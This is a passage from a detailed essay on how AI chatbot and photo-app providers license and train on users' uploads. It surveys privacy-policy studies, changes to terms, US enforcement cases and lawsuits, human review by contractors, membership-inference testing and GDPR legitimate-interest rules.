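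These licences are broad largely for practical reasons. Copyright gives the owner control over copying, adapting, distributing and displaying a work, and a service that stores a text, edits it and sends it back does several of those things. A company with millions of users cannot negotiate each licence separately, and it needs the right to sublicense if another firm runs its servers. These reasons explain most of the rights the licences list, but hardly explain "irrevocable" or "for any purpose". OpenAI's *Business terms* show that narrower wording works. They let OpenAI use a business customer's content only to provide the service, comply with the law and enforce its policies, and OpenAI promises not to use it to develop or improve its services. If an employer had bought the novelist a business account, that promise would cover the same three chapters.

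OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* and xAI's terms also have users warrant that they hold all the rights and permissions they need for what they upload. If a chapter the novelist uploads quotes a song lyric or a friend's letter, she may have broken the contract.

Photo apps use the same kind of clause. FaceApp, which made users look older in photos, caused alarm in 2019 because its licence was irrevocable, like Aragon AI's, and also perpetual.

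### What six American developers disclose

A licence shows only what a provider may do, while a privacy policy is supposed to describe what it does. The Stanford paper *User Privacy and Large Language Models* examines the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers started with each company's main policy as of May 2025, then followed its links and opened chatbot accounts to find related notices and help pages. They collected 28 documents, including six for OpenAI, and coded them by hand using a scheme based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. A second team member reviewed each person's coding.

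All six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The documents support this well for five of them, if Anthropic's policy change that autumn is included. Amazon's privacy policy does not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a single sentence in the chat window, which tells users that Amazon may use their interactions, files and images to improve its AI models. The inference is fair, although the researchers' table lists Amazon as "Not Specified".

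The study is less dependable on uploads because its text and table are inconsistent. The text lists OpenAI among the companies that may train on uploaded files and Google among those that may train on images, but the table marks OpenAI "Not Specified" for documents and Google "No" for images. Microsoft's position is clearer. It excludes the contents of uploaded files from training and says it tries to blur faces and remove metadata before training on images.

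Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user chooses three or 36 months, while Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some chats indefinitely. Google trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in, and Microsoft does not train on chats from signed-in users under 18. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accept users from the age of 13 and mention no exception for teenagers, so the researchers infer that these companies probably train on teenagers' chats.

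### What six contracts require

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT from the position of a consumer in the EU. They archived 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025, and included a privacy policy only if the company had made it part of the terms, which OpenAI expressly does not. Four annotators worked in six different pairs, one for each service, and both members of a pair answered 59 questions about that service's terms. In 86 cases across roughly 350 questions, their answers conflicted or one had found something the other had missed. An adjudicator with experience of legal terms then went through these cases with each pair, help that a consumer reading alone does not have.

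Five of the six providers state in their terms that they train on what users enter and receive, and the only control they offer is an opt-out. The sixth, Google, describes training in a privacy notice, which Pandit and colleagues did not count because Google's terms did not link to it.

Among the terms compared, only Claude's allow training even after an opt-out. If a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, Anthropic may train on the conversation regardless of the setting. Claude probably looks more unusual than it is, because the comparison covers only contracts and OpenAI's similar rule appears on a help page. OpenAI's European terms say only that it may use feedback to improve its services without paying for it.

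All six providers make users solely responsible and liable for their inputs, particularly if a third party complains, and accept no liability for inputs themselves. If someone uploads a portrait taken by a professional photographer and the photographer objects, the user has to deal with the complaint. Pandit and colleagues concede that this could be fair, since users choose what they upload, but they object that providers also judge uploads with automated filters that users cannot inspect, and can suspend or close an account over the result. All six also make users liable for outputs, which is harder to defend because the company built the model. Making users liable for uploads seems reasonable at the moment of uploading, when only the user can know who took the portrait, but much less reasonable once the provider has decided to train on the portrait for its own benefit. Pandit and colleagues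 recommend that providers bear liability for data they use this way.

Only Copilot's terms allowed the use of inputs and outputs for advertising, and only Mistral, which makes Le Chat, listed in detail the third parties that receive data. Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI changed some of their terms or policies soon after the analysis ended, but the researchers found in a preliminary check that several of the main problems remained.

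### Longer policies, and slightly fewer vague sentences

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) draws on 74 past and present privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 providers in five countries, collected up to August 2025. The policies averaged 3,346 words, and xAI's averaged 5,646. General software policies averaged 2,178 words in March 2019, but they have probably grown since then too, so the comparison is loose.

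They also measured reading difficulty with a formula that converts sentence and word length into years of American schooling. The median rose from 14.8 years in 2023 to 15.7 in 2025, near the end of a university degree.

It is less clear whether policies have become vaguer. Tao and colleagues found that the share of sentences containing at least one word from a list of obfuscating terms, such as "might" or "sometimes", fell from 81% in 2023 to 75% in 2025. The number of such words in an average policy rose from about 200 to about 300 because the policies grew longer. Pandit and colleagues cite this study as evidence of increasing vagueness, which the count supports but the share does not. The measure is also crude, since "we may train on your photos" can be an exact description when training depends on a setting. An edit by Mistral is easier to interpret. The company had written that it used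 "best practices" to filter personal data out of its training material, and later changed this to "good practices".

Tao and colleagues suggest that providers write this way partly because model behaviour is hard to describe precisely, one policy often has to work under many countries' laws, and products change so fast that a specific statement can soon become false. These difficulties are real, but users still get little help in working out what will happen to a photo.

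### The case for training by default

Providers also have an argument for training on conversations by default. Real conversations reveal failures that invented test questions miss, and everyone who uses the model benefits when the company corrects them. One person's conversations make little difference to the model, so each person has little reason to volunteer them. Most people never change a setting, so an opt-in would leave the company with a small and unrepresentative sample. OpenAI appeals to the shared benefit in the name of its setting, "Improve the model for everyone". Microsoft argues that more varied conversations help Copilot with regional languages and cultural references. Anthropic said in 2025 that users' chats would help it detect harmful content without flagging harmless conversations.

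*User Privacy and Large Language Models* recommends opt-in and treats OpenAI's label as an attempt to make people feel guilty for refusing. That is a little harsh, because the label may well be true. But OpenAI's appeal depends on users leaving the default unchanged, which is the same inertia that makes the default objectionable. If few people would switch training on when asked, as noyb's German survey suggests, their failure to switch it off is weak evidence that they agree to it. The companies' appeals also mention the benefits of sharing but not the risks, so users cannot weigh the two. Training cannot simply be what users give in exchange for a free service, because the same default applies to consumers who pay, as Pandit and colleagues point out.

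The concern about unusual samples is the providers' strongest argument, but it is at least as good a reason for asking people more actively, perhaps with payment, as for not asking them.

### When the terms change after people have joined

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic generally trained on Claude chats only if the user had opted in. On 28 August it announced that it would train on consumer chats unless users declined. Existing users saw a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and, below it in smaller type, a training switch already set to on. To keep using Claude, they had to choose by 28 September, a deadline Anthropic later moved to 8 October. The change covered new and resumed chats, but not dormant chats or business accounts.

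The choice also determined how long Anthropic keeps a user's chats, which is 30 days for people who opt out and five years for people who allow training. A user who clicked "Accept" just to clear the screen therefore agreed to the five years. Still, Anthropic asked every active user and did not apply the new rule to old chats that users didn't resume, which is better than changing the terms online without telling users. Pandit and colleagues found the same default in the terms that November, and King and Saade still included Anthropic in 2026 among the developers that train by default.

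Three companies whose main business was not chatbots retreated when customers noticed similar wording:

- Zoom's terms of March 2023 gave it broad rights to use customer content for machine learning. After an outcry that August, it first promised not to train on audio, video or chats without consent, and within days dropped the exception for consent. The revised terms rule out training its own or other companies' AI models on customers' calls, chats and attachments.
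- Adobe required users to accept new terms in June 2024 that mentioned access to their content by "automated and manual methods". Designers feared for unreleased client work. Adobe said it had never trained its Firefly image models on customer content and rewrote the terms that month to rule this out, except for work that people submit to its stock marketplace.
- WeTransfer announced terms in July 2025 that would have let it use transferred files to improve machine-learning models for content moderation. It removed the reference within days and said it did not train AI on customers' files. The replacement clause still licensed files for "operating, developing, and improving the Service".

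Zoom and Adobe added a prohibition to their contracts. WeTransfer only deleted an explicit permission and kept a general one, so its customers depend more on its public statements. Many of the three companies' customers were professionals who handled confidential material and could switch to other suppliers, which probably explains better than any legal threat why the companies backed down so quickly. All three can still change their terms again.

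Companies can widen licences without any such outcry. An earlier version of xAI's terms gave the company nearly the same list of rights as the later one but did not include "display in public forums". A novelist who joined under the earlier version and kept using Grok would have become subject to the wider licence.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, objects most to retroactive changes in how companies use data. In February 2024 its staff warned AI companies that it may be unfair or deceptive to adopt more permissive data practices, such as training on customers' data, and to disclose this only through a quiet, retroactive amendment. The agency has held this position since 2004, when it acted against Gateway Learning, the seller of Hooked on Phonics. Gateway had promised not to rent out customers' information, changed its policy, and then rented out information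 it had collected under the old promise. The settlement required it to get customers' express consent before applying such a change to data it had already collected. The 2024 warning is guidance, not a rule, and a company that gives clear notice and applies new terms only to new uploads faces much less risk from it.

### Acceptance as a defence in court

Once a user has accepted a company's terms of service, the company can often use them to end a lawsuit. Nicholas Robinson, a Californian, claimed that Meta had violated an anti-hacking law by collecting his voiceprint when he made a call on Messenger. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Robinson had consented by accepting Meta's terms, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026). Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that he accepted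 them when he signed up for his account.

The result depends on the kind of law he used, so the terms might block one user's claim but not another's, even if both made the same call on the same app. Anti-hacking laws forbid access without permission, so general permission can defeat a claim. BIPA requires a specific written release, and a separate BIPA case against Meta continues (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). In June 2026 another ruling let an Illinois woman's voiceprint claims proceed. According to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a form that could identify her.

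Accepting one company's terms can also count as consent to its collecting data through other websites. In April 2026 a magistrate judge dismissed a suit over California food banks whose websites allegedly passed visitors' data to Meta. The visitors had Facebook and Instagram accounts, and the judge held that they had agreed to Meta's privacy policy through continued use, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Data Privacy Class Lawsuit Over Food Bank Sites* (2026). She said they might not have consented to the sharing of medical and financial data, but found that they had not shown enough to avoid dismissal. Inside Class Actions' *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (2026) advises companies that consent arguments based on privacy policies can still succeed this early, before the plaintiff has seen any of the company's internal records.

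Judge Breyer had decided a dispute about uploaded selfies three years earlier. Lensa, a photo app made by Prisma Labs, became very popular in late 2022 for "magic avatars" that turned selfies into cartoon or fantasy portraits. Five users sued under BIPA, alleging that Prisma had captured and kept their facial geometry without proper consent. According to Knowing Machines' *Flora v. Prisma Labs*, they argued that its privacy policy never used the words "biometric" or "facial geometry". They did not deny accepting the terms when they downloaded the app. Those terms required arbitration in Santa Clara County, California, and banned class actions, in which many people sue together. A user who started a case had to pay the filing fee. Users could opt out of arbitration only by notifying Prisma in writing within 30 days.

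The users argued that the arbitration clause was unconscionable, which under California law requires a flaw both in how the contract was made and in its terms. In *Flora v. Prisma Labs, Inc* (2023), Judge Breyer found no flaw in how the contract was made. The users could not negotiate, but they could opt out, and unlike employees they had no reason to fear that opting out would annoy the other side. The terms were short and the arbitration clause had a clear bold heading, so it should not have surprised anyone. He therefore did not have to decide whether the clause's contents were too harsh. The users also pointed out that the location rule conflicted with the consumer standards of JAMS, the arbitration body Prisma had named. The judge removed that rule and enforced the rest, as Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds That Plaintiffs Must Arbitrate Their BIPA Claims* (2023)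 explains.

Prisma claimed that the terms, by adopting JAMS's rules, also let the arbitrator decide whether the dispute belonged in arbitration. Breyer rejected this because nothing suggested that lay users of a photo app had understood it. That is hard to reconcile with his view that the same users had a meaningful chance to send Prisma a written notice within 30 days, since most of them had presumably downloaded the app to get portraits of themselves as, for example, a fairy princess or an astronaut. The order did not decide whether Lensa had scanned faces unlawfully, and anyone who wanted an answer had to bring an individual claim in private.

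### The European test for unfair terms

European consumer law gives judges more room to examine what a contract contains. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, even one who clicked "accept", and the rest of the contract normally remains in force. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including clauses that require consumers to take disputes to arbitration outside the ordinary legal rules and clauses that let a company change the contract without a valid reason stated in it. A clause like Lensa's would have been suspect under that list.

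Pandit and colleagues apply the test to terms on training. Good faith requires plain language and open dealing, but they had to piece together most of the contracts from several documents that mixed consumer and business provisions. They see an imbalance because providers benefit from training while users bear the liability and have to do the work of opting out, and they think it is worse where training continues after an opt-out. They conclude that such terms are potentially unfair and that authorities should investigate.

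A provider could reply that users receive a valuable service, often free, and can switch training off in a minute. A court might accept that argument for a clearly labelled setting. An irrevocable licence to publish someone's private writing for any purpose would be much harder to defend, because the service does not need it and the user gets nothing extra in return. A loose precedent is a 2018 case in which the consumer group UFC-Que Choisir persuaded a Paris court to strike down many of Twitter's terms, including its licence over users' content, partly because French copyright law requires a grant of rights to specify what it covers. If a court treated xAI's clause the same way, xAI would lose the licence whether or not the novelist had read the clause, and she would keep her account.

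## Training reuse: what the record shows

A contract that allows a provider to train on uploads doesn't prove that the provider does so, or that it used a particular person's selfies. Evidence that it trains on uploads has to come from the company itself, an investigator who has seen its records, or a worker who discloses what data was used. Proving that it used those selfies requires linking them to a dataset, which usually only the company could do.

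The statements in this record also differ in legal standing. The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, so a complaint contains allegations. A settlement ends the dispute without a court deciding whether they are true. A company's admission is good evidence when it hurts the company, but weaker when it helps. Courts and regulators make findings after weighing the evidence, but findings are rare in this area, and the three best-documented American cases all ended in settlements. Those cases concern software that recognises faces or speech, so they show how companies have treated uploads but are only indirect evidence about image generators and chatbots.

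### Ever's photo albums

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people installed. In February 2017 it added a feature that used face recognition to group pictures by the people in them. The feature first used publicly available technology, but Everalbum soon began building its own. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc*, the company extracted millions of face images from users' photos between September 2017 and August 2019 and combined them with public datasets. Its software chose clear, non-duplicate faces of people whom users had tagged in enough pictures, so labelling photos "Mom" or "Jane" made them more useful for training.

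Everalbum built four datasets this way, and it left out different users each time.

| Dataset | Users whose photos Everalbum left out | What it did with the resulting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2017 | Nobody on grounds of location | Discarded it after testing |
| April 2018 | People it believed lived in the US or the EU | Discarded it after testing |
| June 2018 | People it believed lived in Illinois, Texas, Washington or the EU | Submitted it to a US government laboratory for accuracy tests |
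| August 2019 | Anyone who had not turned on face recognition or clicked "Yes" to it | Used it in Ever and in products for business customers |

This is detailed enough to almost give some individuals an answer. An Ever user in Illinois who never agreed to face recognition could have been only in the first dataset, if Everalbum guessed her location correctly from her internet address. No user could have worked that out from the app or its privacy policy.

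Even for the August 2019 dataset, which looks the most respectful of users' choices, the pop-up asked people whether they wanted Ever to create albums of them and their friends, without mentioning training. About 300,000 people made a choice, and roughly a quarter of them turned face recognition off. Everalbum then used the photos of people who had agreed to the albums to develop a product that it sold for security, access control and payments. The GDPR requires consent to be specific, so agreeing to the albums would not have covered this use.

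The FTC charged Everalbum with misleading users about their control over face recognition and about the deletion of their photos. It did not allege that training on the photos was itself unlawful. The settlement, finalised in 2021, required Everalbum to obtain express consent before using face recognition on users' photos and to delete the models it had built from them.

Everalbum had already closed the Ever app in 2020, and it renamed itself Paravision in September 2021. In a 2022 compliance report, Paravision told the FTC that it had confirmed the required deletions in writing and that the face recognition it sells was not trained on Ever photos. The FTC's complaint alleges that the company's earlier business products were trained on them. Both statements can be true if the company replaced the technology. Paravision also settled a BIPA class action over the same photos in February 2021,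 according to the law firm Weil.

### Alexa's recordings

When someone speaks to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, Amazon saves the recording and a written transcript. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that Amazon used both to train and improve Alexa for all users. Amazon hardly disputed this, since by the government's account it gave better speech recognition as one of three reasons for keeping children's recordings, along with responding to commands and letting parents review the recordings.

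The dispute was about how long Amazon kept the recordings and what happened when people deleted them. By default, Amazon kept them indefinitely. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, though that figure doesn't show how many recordings Amazon used for training. The government considered the children's recordings especially valuable because children speak differently from adults. Until mid-2019, when a user deleted a recording, Amazon erased the audio but kept the transcript in other storage, where it remained available for improving products. The transcript also disappeared from the user's screen, so a parent would naturally have assumed both were gone.

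Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty under an order that a federal court entered in 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The order also prohibits Amazon from creating or improving any data product with voice data that people have asked it to delete, the FTC reports. If a family used Alexa in the years the case covers, Amazon quite likely trained on the family's recordings, but the case does not identify any particular recording.

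### OkCupid's photos

In September 2014 Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the AI company Clarifai, emailed one of the founders of the dating site OkCupid to say he had realised that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data". OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos, along with demographic and location data. Clarifai paid nothing, and OkCupid set no restrictions on how it could use the photos. OkCupid's privacy policy said it shared personal information only with certain kinds of company, such as service providers and business partners, or after giving users a chance to opt out. The FTC alleges that Clarifai was in none of those groups and that OkCupid did not give users a chance to opt out.

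The FTC filed the complaint and an agreed settlement on 30 March 2026. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas neither admit nor deny the allegations. They pay nothing, because the FTC has no authority to impose penalties for the violations it alleges. The order bars them from misrepresenting OkCupid's privacy practices for 20 years after the court enters it.

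The complaint is about sharing photos, and the best evidence that anyone trained on them comes from Clarifai. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), in April 2026 Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, and told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had deleted any models trained on it. This is close to an admission, because a company has little reason to mention deleting models it never made, but the word "any" leaves a little doubt. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them. The FTC has not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing.

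Jordan Stein, an OkCupid user, sued Clarifai in Illinois in 2020. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2021 because she had not shown that the company directed its business at Illinois, according to *Class Action Claims Clarifai 'Harvested,' Built Database of OKCupid Users' Profile Pictures*. The judge did not decide whether Clarifai had used her photos. Stein sued again in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clarifai Accused of Scraping Biometric Data from OKCupid Photos* (2022).

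### What developers say about generative models

Some of the clearest evidence about generative models comes from developers' own technical papers, because they describe what the developers did, while privacy policies mostly describe what a company may do. According to its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI trained the model partly on prompts that customers typed into a test website, where a recurring notice told them this could happen. The final stage of training used about 31,000 of these prompts. OpenAI took no more than 200 from any one user and filtered the training prompts for personal information. Customers could learn from the paper that OpenAI had trained on prompts from the site, but not whether theirs were included.

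Meta has made similar admissions about images. In September 2023 it said it had trained Emu, its image generator, on public Facebook and Instagram posts, but not on posts shared only with friends and family. The initial training set contained 1.1 billion images, according to Meta's paper on Emu. A year later a Meta executive agreed before an Australian Senate committee that the company had used public photos and text going back to 2007, unless users had made them private. She said Meta did not use the accounts of under-18s, but accepted that it did use pictures of children on their parents' public accounts. Many users had uploaded their photos long before Meta had an image generator.

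For voice, companies more often promise to limit training. Google, for example, says it trains on Gemini audio only if users opt in. Outsiders cannot easily check such promises, and the Alexa case became public because investigators could demand documents.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used for training (Simpson 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*). The summary must include the sources or owners of the data, a rough number of data points, and whether the data include personal information. A summary that listed users' chats as a source would be better evidence than a privacy policy, because it would describe training that had already happened. But a user still couldn't tell from it whether the developer had trained on her diary, because the law requires only categories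 and approximate totals.

xAI has sued to block the law. It argues that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", and that the state cannot force it to speak about them. The trial court refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI has appealed. The company has a reasonable point about the exact mix of sources, which competitors might copy. It is harder to see what a competitor would gain from learning that a developer trains on users' chats, when most large developers already reserve the right to do so in their published terms.

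### When people look at uploads

Human review is a separate use from training, although companies often mention the two together. A contractor can read a chat to investigate abuse without changing the model, and a company can train a model on chats that nobody has read. The two overlap when a contractor rates a chatbot's reply and the company trains the model on the rating.

In August 2025 Business Insider interviewed four contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot through the firms Outlier and Alignerr. They said they had repeatedly seen users' names, phone numbers and email addresses, and they thought unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that some people talked to the chatbot as they would to a friend or partner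 and sent it selfies and explicit photos. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies*, two of the four had seen selfies, and Meta itself had supplied some of the personal details alongside the chats. Meta replied that it limits what contractors see, tells them how to handle personal information, and allows access to some of it for projects on personalisation.

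Another Outlier worker described tamer work to Nieman Lab. She rates replies in anonymised chats from products like Meta AI or ChatGPT, in 30-minute blocks, usually for $17 to $20 an hour. If a user has asked for a cover letter, she checks that the letter includes the experience the job description calls for. Removing the account name from such a chat may not hide who the user is, since a cover letter usually contains its author's name and career history.

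The accounts of four contractors are direct evidence that reviewers see selfies, but they cannot show how often. If a worker remembers a particular picture, her testimony can even establish that a reviewer saw it. Such testimony is much weaker evidence about training, because reviewers seldom know what the company does with a file afterwards.

Human review of footage from Meta's smart glasses was part of preparing training data. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers reported that contractors in Kenya were watching the footage, some of which showed people undressing or on the toilet. One worker doubted that the wearers understood this, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording", Fortune (2026) reports. The footage could come from any user who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. The contractors labelled it to train Meta's systems to interpret what the glasses recorded, according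 to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*. Within two months of the reports, Meta ended its contract with their employer, Sama, and 1,108 workers received redundancy notices. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards, which Sama disputed, and a labour organiser alleged retaliation. Whatever the reason, the cancellation might well deter other reviewers from talking to journalists.

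Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* reports that dozens of consumers have since sued Meta, alleging that it secretly stores private videos from the glasses to train its models. Even if a court found that a wearer had opted in to training, it would still have to ask whether she understood that people would watch the videos.

Regulators have treated employee access to people's recordings separately from the use of recordings to train algorithms. The Alexa complaint alleges that 30,000 Amazon employees could access users' recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, and that about half of them had no business need to. In a case against Ring, Amazon's home camera company, the FTC alleged that customers had not consented to employees viewing their videos or to the company using the videos to train algorithms. Ring faced a payment of $5.8 million, according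 to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### The case over Emu, Muse Image and NameTag

On 4 September 2026 two parents and their children, from Illinois and California, brought a proposed class action against Meta in federal court in Illinois. The A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* describes it as a suit over unreleased face recognition software for Meta's glasses, but the complaint also covers image generators. As their law firm, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), summarises it, the plaintiffs make three allegations about photos on Facebook and Instagram and in Meta's AI products:

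- Meta used uploaded photos to train and test NameTag, which could turn a face seen through the glasses into a numerical "faceprint" and compare it with stored ones.
- Meta trained its image generators Emu and Muse Image on users' photos, and in doing so created and stored biometric information about the people in them.
- Meta can extract and store such information when somebody includes a photo of a face in a prompt.

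In November Meta asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that the plaintiffs cannot show it used their specific photos, and that it is exempt from BIPA because it has a financial services subsidiary, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. Meta has said it trained Emu on an enormous number of users' photos, and its first argument concerns only whether these plaintiffs' photos were among them.

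Meta is right that courts award damages to people whom a defendant has wronged, and that an Instagram account alone does not show that Meta did anything with its owner's face. If an account were enough, people could sue over a rumour. But the proof Meta asks for, if it exists, is on Meta's own servers, and plaintiffs normally get access to a defendant's records only after their case survives a motion to dismiss. When ruling on that motion, a judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they make the claim plausible. If judges demanded proof about individual photos at that stage, companies that kept poor records of their training data would be almost impossible to sue.

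The plaintiffs could try to argue from numbers. Suppose that a company picks training images at random from all the eligible photos on its platform, taking a fraction *p* of them, and that a user has posted *n* eligible photos. The chance that it picked at least one of hers is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If Meta took one photo in a hundred at random, a user with a single photo would have a 1% chance of being in the dataset, while a user with 300 photos would have a chance of about 95%. It is much easier, then, to show that a company probably trained on some photo from a frequent poster than to show that it used a particular one. But selection isn't random in practice. Everalbum filtered photos by sharpness, tags and location, and a similar filter could exclude all 300 of a user's photos. The plaintiffs would therefore need to know Meta's selection rules and whether their own photos were public.

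The argument about specific photos is weaker against the allegation about prompts, because people who gave a photo to Meta's chatbot know they did so and may still have the chat. But they would have to prove what the software did with the face.

### Why tests on the model seldom help

A person can try to find out whether a model trained on their photo by testing the model, a method researchers call membership inference. Training reduces a model's error on each example, so the model tends to make slightly smaller errors on items it has trained on than on similar items it has not. The tester measures the model's error on the photo and compares it with the errors of other models that never trained on that photo. If the error is unusually small, the photo was probably in the training set.

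Testing whether a model was trained on one person's selfie usually fails. A large model may be trained on a given picture only once or a few times among a billion others, so its error on that picture is only slightly different from what it would have been without it. In 2024, Duan and colleagues tried several of these tests on language models with known training data and found that most did little better than guessing. The tester also needs the model's exact error on the item, but a commercial service normally returns only a finished picture or reply.

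Even a fairly good test can leave it unclear whether a model was trained on a particular photo. Suppose a test flags 30% of the photos a model was trained on and 5% of those it wasn't, and that before the test there is a one in ten chance that the company used a woman's selfie. If the test flags the selfie, the chance rises to 40%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls only to about 8%. In practice, she wouldn't know the 5% figure. To measure it properly, she would need a copy of the model trained on everything except her photo, which only the developer could make.

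If the woman also put the same selfie on a public website, the company may have scraped it from there. A positive result would then be correct, but it would not show that the company had used her upload.

The tests work better for someone who plans ahead. A writer could put a long random string in a document before uploading it, keep a thousand similar strings private, and later check whether the model assigns the uploaded string a higher probability than all the others. If the model had never trained on the document, this would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand. Few people take this precaution before uploading their diaries, and it fails if the provider removes odd strings from its training data. It is much stronger evidence if the model reproduces an item it has memorised, but for most single items this never happens.

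### Fears that the evidence did not support

A company's records can show whether it trained AI on users' data much faster than any test can. In January 2025 a LinkedIn customer sued the company in California, alleging that it had passed customers' private messages to other firms to train AI models. He dropped the case within about ten days. His lawyer said LinkedIn had shown them evidence that it had not used private messages for this purpose. No court examined that evidence, but it convinced the plaintiff and his lawyer, who had a strong incentive to find fault with it.

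In November 2025, the security company Malwarebytes reported that Google had begun using people's emails to train its AI models. Google denied training Gemini on the contents of Gmail, and Malwarebytes corrected its article, explaining that it had misunderstood the wording of settings that had existed for years. The correction removed the basis for the claim, but nobody outside Google had inspected the training data. Users mostly have to take such denials on trust. OkCupid denied to its users that it had released their information to Clarifai, but the FTC now alleges that it had given Clarifai nearly three million of their photos.

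## Legitimate interest: how European law allows training without consent

In Europe, training AI on people's uploads without their consent can be legal. Consent is only one of six legal grounds the GDPR offers for using personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, notes in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that the law doesn't rank these grounds, so consent isn't the default.

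### A separate ground for each purpose

When a man pays an avatar app to turn photos of himself into a cartoon, his contract with the company is a sufficient legal ground for using the photos to make the cartoon, but not for training on them, because the company can make the same cartoon without training another model. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took this view of ChatGPT in April 2023, when it told OpenAI to stop citing its contract with users as the ground for training and to rely on consent or legitimate interest instead.

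The company's choice of legal basis affects what the man can do later. If it relies on consent, he can withdraw that consent at any time without giving a reason. If it relies on legitimate interest, he can object under Article 21, but only for reasons connected with his own situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds. If it could rely on the contract, he would have neither right.

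One purpose can be hard to separate from another, since an app may also adapt to a customer's earlier uploads. The EDPB suggests asking whether the use affects only that customer's service or changes the service for all customers. By that standard, storing a customer's allergies so that a chatbot can remember them serves a different purpose from training the company's next model on that information.

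### When avatar photos become training data

The app can have a sound legal ground for training and still break the GDPR's purpose limitation rule. Under Article 5, a company must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them.

If the app tells the man before he uploads anything that it will draw his cartoon and also train on his photos, both are original purposes, and each needs its own legal ground. If the company decides to train on the photos only a year later, it has to show that training is compatible with drawing the cartoon, or get his consent. It also has to tell him before it starts training.

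Article 6(4) lists what the company must consider: the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the photos, how sensitive they are, the possible consequences for him, and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes). The link is weak here because the cartoon was for him and the training is for future customers. The context was a single purchase from a company he may never use again. The consequences are probably slight if his photos disappear among millions of others, but pseudonymisation does little to protect a picture of a face.

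In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a comparable reuse of customer data. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had copied subscribers' data into a test database after a server failure and used it to find and fix errors. The Court saw a real link between fixing those errors and serving those subscribers, who would otherwise have suffered the faults. However, Digi forgot to delete the copy, which stayed online for well over a year until an ethical hacker found it. The Court held that a company may not keep a test database longer than the tests require. An avatar app would have a decent argument from this case for using the man's photos to find out why it draws spectacles badly, but not for using them to build a security product for other businesses, as Everalbum did with its customers' albums.

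The EDPB did not analyse compatibility, but it expects companies to describe the purpose of training to regulators in some detail. The description should include the type of model, what it is meant to do and, if the company already knows, whether it will sell the model.

### The three-part test

To rely on legitimate interest, a company must show that it is pursuing a legitimate interest, that it needs the personal data to do so, and that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override that interest. It must also document its reasoning.

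To count as legitimate, an interest must be lawful, precisely stated, and real and present rather than speculative. A commercial interest can qualify, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2024. The European Data Protection Board's examples include developing a chatbot to assist users and improving the detection of security threats. Few companies will fail this requirement, but one that stored everyone's voice recordings for a possible future product probably would.

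**Necessity.** The training must actually serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive way of doing so. The EDPB adds that using personal data is unnecessary if a model could do the job without it, and it asks regulators to look closely at how much is used. Much depends on how good the alternative has to be. The EDPB refers to alternatives that would achieve the purpose "just as effectively", but in a 2008 case it cites in a footnote, an adviser to the Court of Justice thought it enough for the alternative to "perform adequately". A provider can almost always argue that real conversations work a little better than invented ones. Under the adviser's standard, that argument fails whenever synthetic data, paid volunteers or users who opt in would produce an adequate model.

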